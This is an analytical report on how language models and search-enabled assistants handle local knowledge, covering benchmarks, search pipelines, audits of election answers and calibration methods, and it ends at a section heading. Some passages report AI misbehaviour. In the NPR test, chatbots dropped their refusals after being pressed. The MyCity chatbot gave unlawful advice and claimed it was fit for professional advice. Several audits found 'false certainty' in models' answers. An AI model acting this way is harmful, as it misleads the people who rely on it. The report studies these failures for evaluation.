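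The study dates from November 2025, and newer models have replaced all the ones it tested. Its percentages describe the models of mid-2025, but tests of their successors have also found the contrast between narrative and numerical questions.

### Facts in prose and facts in tables

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, on 100 questions about official statistics, such as a country's fertility rate. It asked each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, changing only the country. In English, the eight models averaged 49% to 50% on the British and American versions and 20% on the Nigerian version. The three strongest models scored between 66% and 79% on the British and American versions, but no model exceeded 31% on the Nigerian version in any language.

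The team then gave Claude Opus 5 a larger set of 6,689 English questions covering all 54 African countries. It answered 97.7% of the questions on politics correctly and 95.8% of those on culture, but only 26.0% of those on statistics. A tester who asked only about capitals, leaders and landmarks would have concluded that the model knew Africa well.

Gao and colleagues attribute the weakness on numbers to the architecture of language models, which they consider poorly suited to quantities tied to a place. The NaijaFacts results count against this, since the same models recalled about half of the British and American figures but only a fifth of the comparable Nigerian ones. Afolabi and colleagues offer a more convincing explanation. The Nigerian figures are all public, but they are in tables in PDF reports, and models learn mostly from prose. Models may therefore learn very little about a number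 that few people have quoted in a sentence.

They also argue that out-of-date training does not explain the gap, because models did no better on Nigeria's 2006 census (9.2%) than on its 2024 health survey (8.6%). This evidence is thin, since only three of the questions draw on the 2006 census. The Nigerian set is also narrow, with 81 of its 100 questions coming from one survey report, so a model that had learned that report would have done very well. The results for the other African countries make it unlikely that this one report explains the whole deficit.

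*CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and three commercial ones on 3,132 multiple-choice questions about the 13 regions of mainland France and Corsica. The researchers used a model to draft the questions from French documents. The best open-weight model, Luciole-23B, did much better on institutions and government than on population figures.

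Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, collected more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages, mostly from school, professional and licensing exams in 86 countries. They sorted them into four types:

- *Region-agnostic* questions have the same answer everywhere, as in mathematics.
- *Region-conditional* questions have an answer that changes with the jurisdiction, such as a speed limit.
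- *Region-anchored* questions concern a place but have an answer that is widely documented, such as a capital city.
- *Region-embedded* questions concern a place and have an answer found mainly in local-language or specialist sources, such as the name of a folk instrument.

The four commercial models in that study scored an average of 14.5 points lower on embedded questions than on anchored ones. The definition guarantees some of this gap, because GPT-5.5 labelled the questions by judging how well English sources document each fact. Human annotators agreed with its labels on 76% of a sample.

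| Test and model | Better-known facts | Less-known facts |
|---|---|---|
| LocalBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro without search | Narrative: 52.5% | County statistics: 12.8% |
| NaijaFacts, Claude Opus 5 on 54 countries | Politics: 97.7% | Official statistics: 26.0% |
| CARTE, Luciole-23B | Institutions: 86.4% | Population: 64.2% |
| INCLUDE-2.0, four commercial models | Widely documented: 83.8% | Locally embedded: 69.3% |

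The percentages can be compared only within a row, because guessing scores about 25% on the multiple-choice tests and almost nothing on the others. For the zoning question, the pattern suggests that a model is more likely to know that a town has a board, and what the local paper wrote about a famous case, than to know how many applications the board approved last year.

### Size of place

CARTE partly supports the expectation that models know more about large places. Luciole-23B scored 88.7% on questions about France as a whole, 81.2% on the Paris region and 65.0% on Centre-Val de Loire, a less prominent region south-west of Paris. Corsica is an exception, because 27 of the 32 open-weight models scored above their own average on it even though it has the smallest population of the 13 regions. The Corsican set has only 107 questions, so individual scores are imprecise, but a result this consistent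 across models is hard to dismiss. Perhaps more has been written about Corsica than about an ordinary region because it is an island with its own language and a turbulent history, or perhaps it is harder to confuse with its neighbours.

Population is also a poor guide to how much models know about African countries. Claude Opus 5's scores ranged from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco, with 36.0% for Nigeria, the continent's most populous country. The amount of usable text about a place probably matters more than its population. Afolabi and colleagues doubt that online prominence explains the Nigerian gap, because the United States is far more prominent online than the United Kingdom and models know both equally well. But there may already be so much text about both countries that more wouldn't help, in which case we can learn little from them about places with far less.

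The shortage of text affects the tests as well as the models. LocalBench has equal numbers of census questions for urban, suburban and rural counties, but 55% of its forum and newspaper questions concern urban counties and only 20% rural ones (calculated by subtracting the census questions from its totals), because there was less rural material to write questions from. None of the tests measures knowledge at the level of a street or a single firm, and a US county can contain millions of people. Results for smaller units would probably be worse, though this is an extrapolation.

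Some questions are too hard for nearly every model. Romanou and colleagues call a question "knowledge-dark" if a group of 23 models did no better than chance on it, both in its original language and in English. The share of knowledge-dark questions was 13.6% among the anchored and embedded questions overall, 30.0% among those on Nigeria and 34.2% among those on Ghana. Romanou and colleagues caution against comparing countries directly, since each country's questions come from different exams.

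"Dark" is also a stronger word than the definition justifies. With four options, chance is 25%, so a question could count as dark even if five of the 23 models answered it correctly. Most of the 23 are open-weight models, many of them small, and the best commercial models may know the answers to some dark questions. Other dark questions may have a faulty answer key. When Almeida Carneiro and colleagues rechecked 190 questions that more than 90% of their models had missed, they threw out 41, usually because statistical sources conflicted or more than one answer was defensible. A tester who finds that every model fails should check the question before concluding that the knowledge is missing.

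Newer and larger models narrow the recorded gap. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored about 95% on CARTE, and two versions of GLM-5.3 scored 85% to 87%. An earlier Gemini model drafted the questions, which may have helped its successor. The GLM models had no such advantage, but they beat every open-weight model in the main comparison by about ten points.

### The language of the question

Residents often ask in the local language, which can change whether a model answers correctly. In INCLUDE-2.0, all four commercial models did better on region-specific questions in the original language than in English, by 4.3 to 9.7 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 13.6% of those questions right only in the original language and 3.8% right only in English. Most open-weight models did better in English. GPT-5.5 translated the questions into English, and people did not check all of the translations, so clumsy translation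 may explain part of the commercial models' advantage in the original language.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate two effects that such comparisons mix. A model may understand English better than Telugu in general, but have learned facts about Telugu-speaking places mainly from Telugu text. The team tested about 80 models on 13 languages with two sets of questions, one about the local culture and one with no cultural content. They used a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, which treats the chance of a right answer as depending on ability minus difficulty:

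P(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

For each set of questions they subtracted a model's ability in English from its ability in the local language. The gap on culture-free questions measures general command of the language. Subtracting it from the gap on cultural questions leaves the part that is due to better access to local knowledge:

access advantage = gap on cultural questions − gap on culture-free questions

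For Telugu and Nepali, the average gap was −1.22 on culture-free questions and −0.27 on cultural ones, so the access advantage was 0.95. With these gaps, if a model would answer a question correctly half the time in English, its chance in the local language would be about 23% for a culture-free question and about 43% for a cultural one. The model still does better in English on cultural questions, but by much less than its weaker command of the local language would suggest.

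The access advantage favoured the local language in 98% of model-language combinations. In the four commercial models it usually appeared without any correction, because they handle other languages nearly as well as English. The calculation assumes that translating a question does not change its difficulty. If a local term becomes vague in English, the English version is harder, and the local language gains an advantage unrelated to what the model knows. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by having native speakers check every translation.

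NaijaFacts seems to conflict with these results, since the eight models averaged 20% on Nigerian statistics in English and 11% in Yoruba. This is probably because Nigeria publishes its official statistics in English, so Yoruba text gives no special access to them. Asking the models to answer Yoruba questions in English recovered only 1.9 points, which suggests that they lacked the figures and were not just struggling to express them in Yoruba. The drop from English to Yoruba was larger, at 22 to 24 points, on British and American statistics, where higher English scores left more room to fall. The best language for a local question is probably the one people used to write about the matter. For example, a Welsh village may discuss a planning dispute in Welsh while the council publishes the decision in both Welsh and English.

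### The right fact for the wrong place

A model may give a wrong local answer because it lacks the correct fact, because it has the fact but fails to use it, or because it uses a fact that is correct somewhere else. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) gives the example of when the school year starts. "September" is right in the United States but wrong in Australia and Japan, and a model may well have been trained on all three answers without learning when to use each.

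LocalNewsQA has 18,700 multiple-choice questions based on English-language news from 17 countries. Most of the questions name the country. The other 1,700 supply the country as separate context, and each has a different right answer in a second country. A model passes this paired test only if it favours each country's answer when the context names that country. Scoring one country alone would miss a model's tendency to default to that country, since a model that always gives the American answer gets every American question right.

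Mukherjee and colleagues also tested a remedy. They trained small models from scratch on news articles, with and without a label before each article giving its web address, country and continent, and gave both versions the labels during the test. With 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the version trained without labels switched correctly on 6.0% of pairs and the version trained with them on 7.8%. With 3 billion, the figures were 21.4% and 24.1%. Increasing the size of the model helped much more than adding labels to the training text. Even 24.1% is low, but these research models are far smaller than the ones people use for advice, and the rates do not carry over to commercial assistants.

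The paper interprets a failure to switch as a sign that the model knows both answers but cannot choose between them. However, a model that had learned only the American answer would fail in the same way. To tell the two apart, a tester can first ask the question once for each place, naming the place each time. If the model gets either version wrong, it lacks that fact or cannot retrieve it. If it gets both right, the tester can remove the name from the question and give the location earlier in the conversation. If the model then answers wrongly, it has failed to apply a fact it knows.

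A model may misapply a rule it knows or lack a local fact, and the two problems need different remedies. Whether a roofer needs a licence, for example, depends on the US state. A model that has learned every state's rules needs only to know where the house is, and it can either ask or say which state its answer assumes. If it has never seen the rule for one small town, knowing the location will not help and someone must look the rule up. Similarly, a model that applies the general American law of variances to Houston, which has no zoning, is misapplying a familiar rule. If it doesn't know that a neighbourhood committee has written a letter, it is missing a fact. A warning that local rules may vary would fit both cases, so it would not tell the user which one applies.

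### What an answer key leaves out

All these tests mark answers against a key, so they can include only recorded facts that have one right answer. INCLUDE-2.0 draws on exams, so its facts have been taught as well as written down. LocalNewsQA requires published evidence for every answer. The tests therefore measure how much recorded knowledge a model has and leave out tacit knowledge, including nearly everything that a clerk at a builders' merchant or a regular at zoning hearings could add.

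LocalBench illustrates the problem best because its framework also includes people's emotional bonds with a place and their familiarity with it through the senses. Yet 720 of its 838 questions on emotional connection come from census data. One of its indicators of direct physical experience of a place is the number of one-person farming, forestry and fishing businesses per 1,000 residents. A resident of thirty years would probably get that figure wrong, and a model could get it right without knowing anything about what the place is like. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge a contractor or a street.

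The scoring also gives no credit when a model says it does not know. CARTE included "I don't know" among the options for every question and marked it wrong. Luciole-23B chose it 3.1% of the time and gave a wrong answer to another 21.3% of the questions. NaijaFacts also counted refusals as errors. Guessing at every Nigerian statistic could only help a model's score, although a user who relied on the guesses would be worse off.

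LocalBench's rules for writing questions exclude much of what people ask about places. They list "Which business do people like?" and "What do residents want?" as unacceptable because neither has a single verifiable answer. In one example, the filter rejected "What do people think about the schools in Adams County?", which a parent about to move there would want answered, and sent it back with an instruction to focus on measurable aspects of education.

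## What web search adds to local answers, and what it misses

A question about what people think of the schools in Adams County has no single correct answer, but an assistant with web search can at least look for what parents there have written. In LocalBench, however, search improved one model's accuracy on narrative questions only slightly and made another's worse. Much depends on how the model searches and uses what it finds.

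Suppose a homeowner asks whether a roofing firm is reliable. An assistant with search goes through five steps, and at each one it can miss something a neighbour would know.

| Step | What the assistant does | What it can lose about the roofer |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Turns the question into one or more search phrases | That the roof is slate, or that the house is in another town |
| Index | Searches the pages that a search provider has stored | Court judgments behind a search form, posts in private groups |
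| Selection | Picks a few results to read | The one forum thread where a customer describes a leak |
| Merging | Combines the results into one answer | Which reviews date from before the firm changed hands |
| Citation | Links statements to pages | That three of the pages copy the firm's own website |

### Turning the question into a search

ChatGPT typically rewrites a user's question into one or more targeted queries, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Search*. The rewriting may use memories saved from earlier conversations, and ChatGPT may estimate the user's location from their IP address, according to another OpenAI help page. For example, if a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, ChatGPT may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco".

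Searching near the user's estimated location works well for finding dinner, but less well for a woman in Leeds who wants a roofer for her mother's house on the coast, because the search uses her location instead of the house's. Rewriting a question as a search query can also change its meaning. If she asks whether a firm is reliable, a search for its name plus "reviews" replaces "reliable" with "well reviewed", and the later steps can't restore the original question.

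Even with a full address, an assistant may not identify the right place. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises a Washington Post review of 3,000 chatbot-written voter guides. The chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time, and 22% of the districts they did name were wrong, so only about 41% of attempts produced the right district. A failed lookup is less harmful than a wrong district if the assistant admits the failure, because the voter can then find the district on an official site.

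### What the search engine holds

An assistant can retrieve only what its search provider has indexed. beSpacific's *How does ChatGPT conduct local searches?* quotes a Search Engine Land article which reported that ChatGPT's local results drew on Bing's index, though ChatGPT ordered them in its own way. ChatGPT would have had trouble finding a roofer missing from that index, even one well known in town.

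Web search often finds no local reporting because none exists. If no reporter attended a planning meeting, for example, a better search engine won't find an article about it. Public Interest News Foundation's *Local News Report 2025* (2025) counts 37 British local authority districts, home to 4.4 million people, as news deserts. In 27 of them no local outlet covers the area at all, and the other ten have no dedicated outlet. The United States has 8.2 reporters per 100,000 people, down from about 40 in 2002, according to testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee.

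Assistants also leave out some existing reporting for reasons unrelated to its quality. When OpenAI launched its search feature in 2024, a journalist at Poynter (2024), an American journalism institute, asked about several Florida cities. Only 32 of the first 100 links came from newsrooms that had no deal with OpenAI. One ChatGPT reply cited OpenAI's legal dispute with the South Florida Sun Sentinel as the reason for not quoting the paper. This was one person's test of a new product, but a later study by the British think tank IPPR found a similar gap. City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* reports that ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC in the study, while Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, used it in 52.5% of responses. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of public sources and that the company respects publishers' choices. Whatever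 the reason, a user who asks about a street will not know that the search left out a major newsroom.

### Reviews of a contractor

A web search about a roofer is likely to turn up mostly reviews. These contain first-hand local knowledge that no official register has, but they come only from customers who chose to write one.

Suppose two firms have each done 100 jobs. One in five satisfied customers posts a review, and half of the dissatisfied ones would post one if the firm didn't settle with them. Firm A leaves 20 customers dissatisfied, so ten would complain online, but its owner refunds eight of those ten in return for their silence. Firm B leaves ten dissatisfied and settles with none of them.

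| | Satisfied customers | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 80 | 16 | 2 | 89% |
| Firm B | 90 | 18 | 5 | 78% |

An assistant that summarised these reviews perfectly would still recommend the firm with twice as many unhappy customers. Some homeowners might count the refunds in Firm A's favour, but only if they knew about them. A 2016 US law voids clauses in standard-form contracts that forbid customers to post reviews, but it does not prevent such settlements because it does not cover individually negotiated terms.

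Some reviews are also fake. In *Fake It Till You Make It* (2016), the economists Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas found that Yelp had filtered out about 16% of reviews of Boston-area restaurants as suspicious. Suspicious praise was more likely for restaurants that had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and less likely for chains than for independents. The 16% is only a rough measure of fraud, because the filter can miss convincing fakes and remove honest reviews. Still, many roofing firms are small, independent and thinly reviewed, which is a reason for caution about their good reviews.

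Changes of ownership cause a different problem, because even honest reviews can mislead. Suppose a firm collected 120 reviews averaging 4.8 stars under its founder and six averaging 2.5 under a new owner. The overall average is still 4.7. A neighbour would say that the firm has gone downhill since the sale. An assistant could notice this by comparing reviews by date and finding the sale in a company register, but it has no reason to look if it searched only for the rating.

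Most published tests of local business search check simpler things. Near Media's *Search Beats AI, Google 'Gaslighting,' Double Pack, GBP Slackers* describes a benchmark by Birdeye, which sells marketing software to local businesses. Birdeye ran 2,400 "near me" prompts across urban, suburban and rural Illinois and found Google more accurate than ChatGPT. Accurate listings help someone phone a roofer, but they do not show whether the roofer does good work.

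### Which sources assistants use

The most detailed test of sources for local questions comes from Searchable, which sells services to make businesses more visible in AI answers and so gains if publishers worry about being invisible. Waugh (2026) reports its findings for the trade publication Press Gazette in *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources*. Searchable asked five assistants 20 questions about each of 100 UK towns and cities, on subjects such as crime, planning, roads and council decisions. It used 30,000 prompts in total, which suggests that it put each question to each assistant three times. The answers contained 244,725 citations, about eight per answer.

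ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3% of questions and local news for 0.9%. Police websites appeared in 95.9% of answers to crime questions. Wales Online, ranked 18th, was the only local title among ChatGPT's 20 most-cited news sources for local queries.

Waugh also reports that ChatGPT cited local newspapers 21.2% of the time and national ones 18.8%, which seems to contradict the figure of 0.9%. Both figures for local newspapers could be right if 21.2% is a share of news citations only, in which case news would make up about 4% of everything ChatGPT cited. Waugh does not explain how the figures relate, so neither is strong evidence alone. The heavy use of official sources is clearer, and a count by MHP Group (2026), a public relations firm, suggests that it is partly specific to ChatGPT. On questions about British politics, ChatGPT cited the government's website about six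 times as often as Gemini or Claude did.

A larger American study found much more use of local news. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports on tests that the consultancy Dewey Digital ran for her nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. The tests collected 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 close races in the 2026 midterm elections, using questions worded from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Local and regional outlets supplied 17% of the 1.57 million citations, compared with 10.8% for national outlets. On questions that repeated attacks on Democratic candidates, the local share rose to 31%.

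The studies covered different countries, assistants and questions, so they do not refute each other. Gardner's team attributes the rise on attack questions to the question rather than the product. That fits the British result, since a council's website is the natural source for a bin collection day or a planning decision, while reporters write about a candidate's record. An assistant may therefore find local journalism when a question is openly about a controversy, but miss it when the user does not know there is one. For example, someone who asks when a road will reopen may get the council's date without learning that the council has already missed it twice.

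Good coverage can also rank too low to be found. *Manchester Evening News editor says Google AI summaries hurt local journalism* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports editor Sarah Lester's account of an attack on a Manchester synagogue in 2025. She says 28 of the newspaper's journalists were working at the time, but their coverage appeared on page eight of Google. Lester has a commercial interest in the complaint, but the case shows that a well-staffed local newsroom does not guarantee that a reader or an assistant will find its reporting.

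### Combining sources into an answer

Elections give the best evidence on how assistants use the pages they find, because voting rules are local, written down and checkable. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) reviewed 2,400 answers for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online disinformation. In June 2026 they asked six free consumer models 20 questions about each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, with web search available. For each state, 15 questions were ordinary ones about how to vote, and five contained misleading claims. Seven analysts compared the answers to the ordinary questions with reference answers the team had compiled from official sources.

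In English, 71% of those answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were correct at the core but incomplete or unclear, and 12% were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 did best with 89%, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 84%, and the other four scored between 61% and 66%. In Spanish, only 55% of answers were accurate and complete, mostly because answers left out conditions and deadlines. The team ran each question only once per model and language. They also chose states with recent changes and disputes, so the percentages describe difficult cases, not the whole country.

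The share of official sources did not explain which models did well. Government pages made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's, yet both scored far above the rest. Answers without citations were much worse, with only a third complete, and de la Fuente and colleagues think the model probably had not searched when it cited nothing.

Search often returned outdated rules. For example, Arizona voters whose signature on a postal ballot does not match the one on file have a few days after the election to fix the problem. Every model except Gemini gave the limit as five business days, but a temporary law had changed it to five calendar days. For the election on Tuesday 3 November 2026, that moved the deadline from the following Tuesday to Sunday, so a voter who trusted the outdated answer could have arrived two days late.

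Comparing errors across models can help show whether the problem lies in the available information or in the models themselves. In Arizona, no model got more than 70% of its answers right, and the scores were close together. De la Fuente and colleagues infer that all the models had trouble finding up-to-date information. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggests differences between the models. A developer could make the same comparison for other local questions. For example, if every assistant gives the same wrong date for a town's roadworks, the council probably has an old page online.

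Whether users heard about an exception depended heavily on how they asked. Utah asks voters to write four identifying digits on a postal ballot, but officials will still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When a question was specifically about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about postal voting, only nine mentioned the digits, and four of those explained the exception. A homeowner who asks whether a roofer's insurance covers slate may likewise learn more than one who asks whether the roofer is reliable, but the people who most need local knowledge often don't know which specific question to ask.

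De la Fuente and colleagues found that models repeatedly gave definite answers to questions whose answers were conditional or had recently changed, without saying so. They call this "false certainty." They also warn against extending their results to very local controversies. Elections attract official guidance, voter guides and press coverage that a zoning dispute does not, so the results are closer to a best case for local questions.

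Gardner's tests found a similar error rate with a different method. In an October 2026 sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The error rate on these questions was about 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT.

McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported these results for the US broadcaster NPR. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used its developer interface. Innovating for the Public Good answered that it had compared that interface with the public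 website and found similar results. Anthropic's objection would also apply to de la Fuente and colleagues, who used developer interfaces for five of their six models.

NPR also ran its own test, asking five chatbots which candidates to support in New York races. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, some saying the user was in a hurry, four listed candidates for a liberal and a conservative voter. OpenAI objected that NPR was trying to get a particular response and that few voters use ChatGPT this way. The refusals seem to have followed a rule about political advice rather than an assessment that the chatbots had too little information about the races, since the user's hurry added no such information.

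New York City's MyCity chatbot shows that an assistant can go wrong even when its sources are official and local. The city launched it in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions using more than 2,000 of the city's own web pages. In March 2024 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot was advising people to break the law. It told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, landlords they did not have to accept tenants with housing vouchers, and shops they could refuse cash. The chatbot's page warned that answers might be wrong, but when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes. Mayor Eric Adams kept it online, but in January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down.

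MyCity had little need to find the right place or weigh competing sources, so its errors came mostly from turning pages into an answer. At that step, general knowledge may override a local rule, such as one requiring shops to accept cash, because shops in much of the United States can refuse it. Rau, a commentator on government communication, argues that local authority "is not always machine-legible" and wants councils to mark on each page who issued it, where it applies and why it overrides more general information. That would help with outdated and conflicting rules, but not with facts that councils do not publish.

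False pages can also enter an answer during merging. The Washington Post traced much of the false information in its voter guides to websites that were themselves AI-generated. A small town, or a roofer with a dozen competitors and no press coverage, is an easy target for such pages because a few of them can outnumber the genuine ones.

### What official sources leave out

An official page is usually the best source for what a public body has decided or requires, but a weaker one for disputes, enforcement and reputation.

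Public bodies are often a party to local disputes. Axios' *Google AI search boosts city of San Diego's news narrative* (2026) reports that a search for the city's 2026 budget proposal produced an AI summary whose first reference was Inside San Diego, a news site run by the city. The site also covers subjects such as new charges for rubbish collection. Everything on it may be accurate, but a resident who reads only an AI summary based on it may not find out that anyone objects to the charges.

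Official pages also describe rules more fully than enforcement. A council's website can state that bars must close their terraces at 11 p.m., while residents know that no inspector works after 10 p.m. Boston's zoning code sets a hardship test but gives little hint that the board grants about 90% of applications. Complaint figures can also mislead, because people may stop reporting noise once they conclude that nobody will come.

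A roofer's entry in a licensing register shows that the firm met the state's conditions on a certain date, but not that two former customers settled after leaks or that the clerk at the building merchant would recommend another roofer to his own family. There are good reasons to keep gossip out of registers, and an assistant that repeated an unproven accusation could ruin an honest firm. The risk is that a homeowner will mistake a clean register entry for a good reputation.

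### What a citation suggests to a reader

A link next to a sentence indicates that some page supports it. An answer about a roofer might have six links, to the firm's website, the state register and four directories that copied their text from the firm. Every statement could be correct and properly sourced without any of the information coming from someone who had hired the firm.

Few readers would notice, because few follow the links. Hoodline (2026) reports a Pew Research Center analysis in which people clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on only about 1% of visits. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through. The products differ, and Pew measured actual clicks. The ChatGPT figure is self-reported, so the true rate may well be lower.

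The text of an answer often does not name its sources. Canada's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) audited AI models with web search, testing them on 140 specific news articles. The responses included at least one link to a Canadian site 52% of the time, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. A reader who does not check the links may be unable to tell whether a statement about a town came from its newspaper, its council or a directory in another country.

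The effect of citations on trust is less certain. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, reports that the news brands an answer cited played a crucial part in making it plausible to survey respondents. By contrast, *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) analysed users' preferences between AI answers and found that the quality of the cited news sources made no significant difference to their satisfaction. People may value a trusted name when surveyed and pay it little attention when they want a quick answer. Neither study isolates local questions, but if readers are about as satisfied with weak sources as with strong ones, they are unlikely to notice that all six links about a roofer lead back to the roofer.

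## How a model can tell that its local knowledge is thin

Readers who rarely check sources depend on the assistant to notice when its information is thin. An assistant can inspect its search results, but it has no comparable list of what it learned in training. Researchers have tried using five signals to estimate how well a model knows something.

| Signal | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
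| Confidence stated before answering | The question | The model's estimate that it will answer correctly |
| Confidence stated after answering | The question and the model's answer | Its estimate that this answer is correct |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each word or part-word as the model writes it | An average for the whole answer |
| Agreement across repeated answers | Several answers to the same question | A measure of how far their meanings differ |
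| Internal activations | Numbers that the network computes while processing the text | A separate classifier's estimate that the answer is right |

### Asking the model how sure it is

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic did the founding work in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They studied P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer, judged from the question alone, and P(True), the probability that a proposed answer is true. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that models can sometimes evaluate their own answers this way. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) concludes from the 2022 paper and later work that this ability does not transfer reliably between tasks. Researchers who cannot see inside commercial models now often just ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

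*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes between the percentage confidence a model states before it answers and the one it states afterwards. The first estimates the chance that the model will get the question right, whatever it ends up writing, and the second estimates the chance that the particular answer it gave is right. For example, a model asked who chairs a town's zoning board might reasonably say 30% before answering. If it then produces a name that it associates only with the town's school, it should lower the figure. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two kinds of confidence on 1,800 questions per subject area. Confidence stated after answering was more accurate in nearly every setting, but usually not by much, and the largest gains were in mathematics.

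Stated percentages separate right answers from wrong ones poorly. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that they cluster on a few values that right and wrong answers share, even in models trained to be calibrated. Calibration is easier to repair. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16 to 0.27, which fell to 0.032 or less after the researchers fitted a correction using questions with known answers. But such a correction might show that "90%" means 75% on trivia without showing what it means on questions about local roofers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that standard reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for well-judged confidence, improved ECE but made stated confidence worse at separating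 right answers from wrong ones.

### Token probabilities and repeated answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Averaging these probabilities over the answer gives a confidence score without another prompt. For example, the geometric mean for two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

The training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant can make the probabilities it assigns to its answers less reliable. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five open models before and after such training on 22,267 factual questions. The number of wrong answers each model gave with an average probability of at least 95% rose from between 38 and 104 to between 560 and 2,061. For one model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, the expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the average gap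 between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.017 to 0.264. These confident errors were most common for subjects with few to moderate numbers of Wikipedia readers, which would include many small towns. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

Token probabilities also depend on wording. A model that is sure of a closing time may divide its probability between "11 p.m." and "eleven at night". Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, avoids this by comparing meanings. As *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes the method, the tester has the model answer the same question several times with some randomness, groups the answers that mean the same, adds up the probability p of each group, and calculates

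semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Suppose we ask a model ten times when a bar must close its terrace. If six answers are 11 p.m., three are midnight and one is 10 p.m., the entropy is about 0.90, using each answer's share as its probability. If all ten answers are 11 p.m., the entropy is 0.

A wrong answer can also have a semantic entropy of zero. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that a model can score zero on a question it has learned thoroughly, but also on one it has barely encountered, if it keeps repeating the same mistake. How often models repeat a mistake this way depends on which errors one counts. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), about 12% of a small Llama model's invented answers were identical in all ten runs. Huang and colleagues looked only at errors that already had high token probabilities, and 68.4% of those were repeated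 unchanged. In their tests, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.78 for raw models and 0.51, almost chance, for the trained assistants.

### Internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers record these for thousands of questions with known answers and train a simple classifier, or probe, to predict which questions the model will answer correctly. A probe can make its prediction before the model starts writing. The best probes in *Future Confidence Distillation* were better predictors than the model's own stated confidence.

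The probes seem to detect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave two small open models 12,293 factual questions and sorted the wrong answers by how strongly they depended on the subject's name. Some errors draw on a real association, as when a model says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city he is linked to in other ways. Others are invented, as when a model gives a birthplace for somebody it has no information about. For the Llama model, detectors picked out the invented answers well (AUROC 0.86 to 0.93) and the errors based on real associations poorly (0.48 to 0.69).

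Among the least-read-about subjects, 94% of all answers were errors without an association and only 1% were errors with one. Among the most-read-about subjects, 34% were errors without an association and 14% were errors with one. An invented answer about an obscure roofing firm should therefore be fairly easy to detect. Questions about a well-known neighbourhood are riskier, because the model has many associations with its name and some of them do not answer the question.

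Probes also lose much of their accuracy on new sets of questions, as *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) explain one reason in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. If a model is weak at history, a probe can score well by predicting failure on every history question, without detecting whether the model knows the answer to a particular one.

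In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the signal is private to a model. They used probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Probes on a different model's activations for the same question did about as well as probes on the model's own. The two kinds of probe differed only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On those, a model's own activations had an advantage of roughly 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. Probes apparently pick up mostly information about the question, which another model could also use.

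### A test on local questions in Marathi

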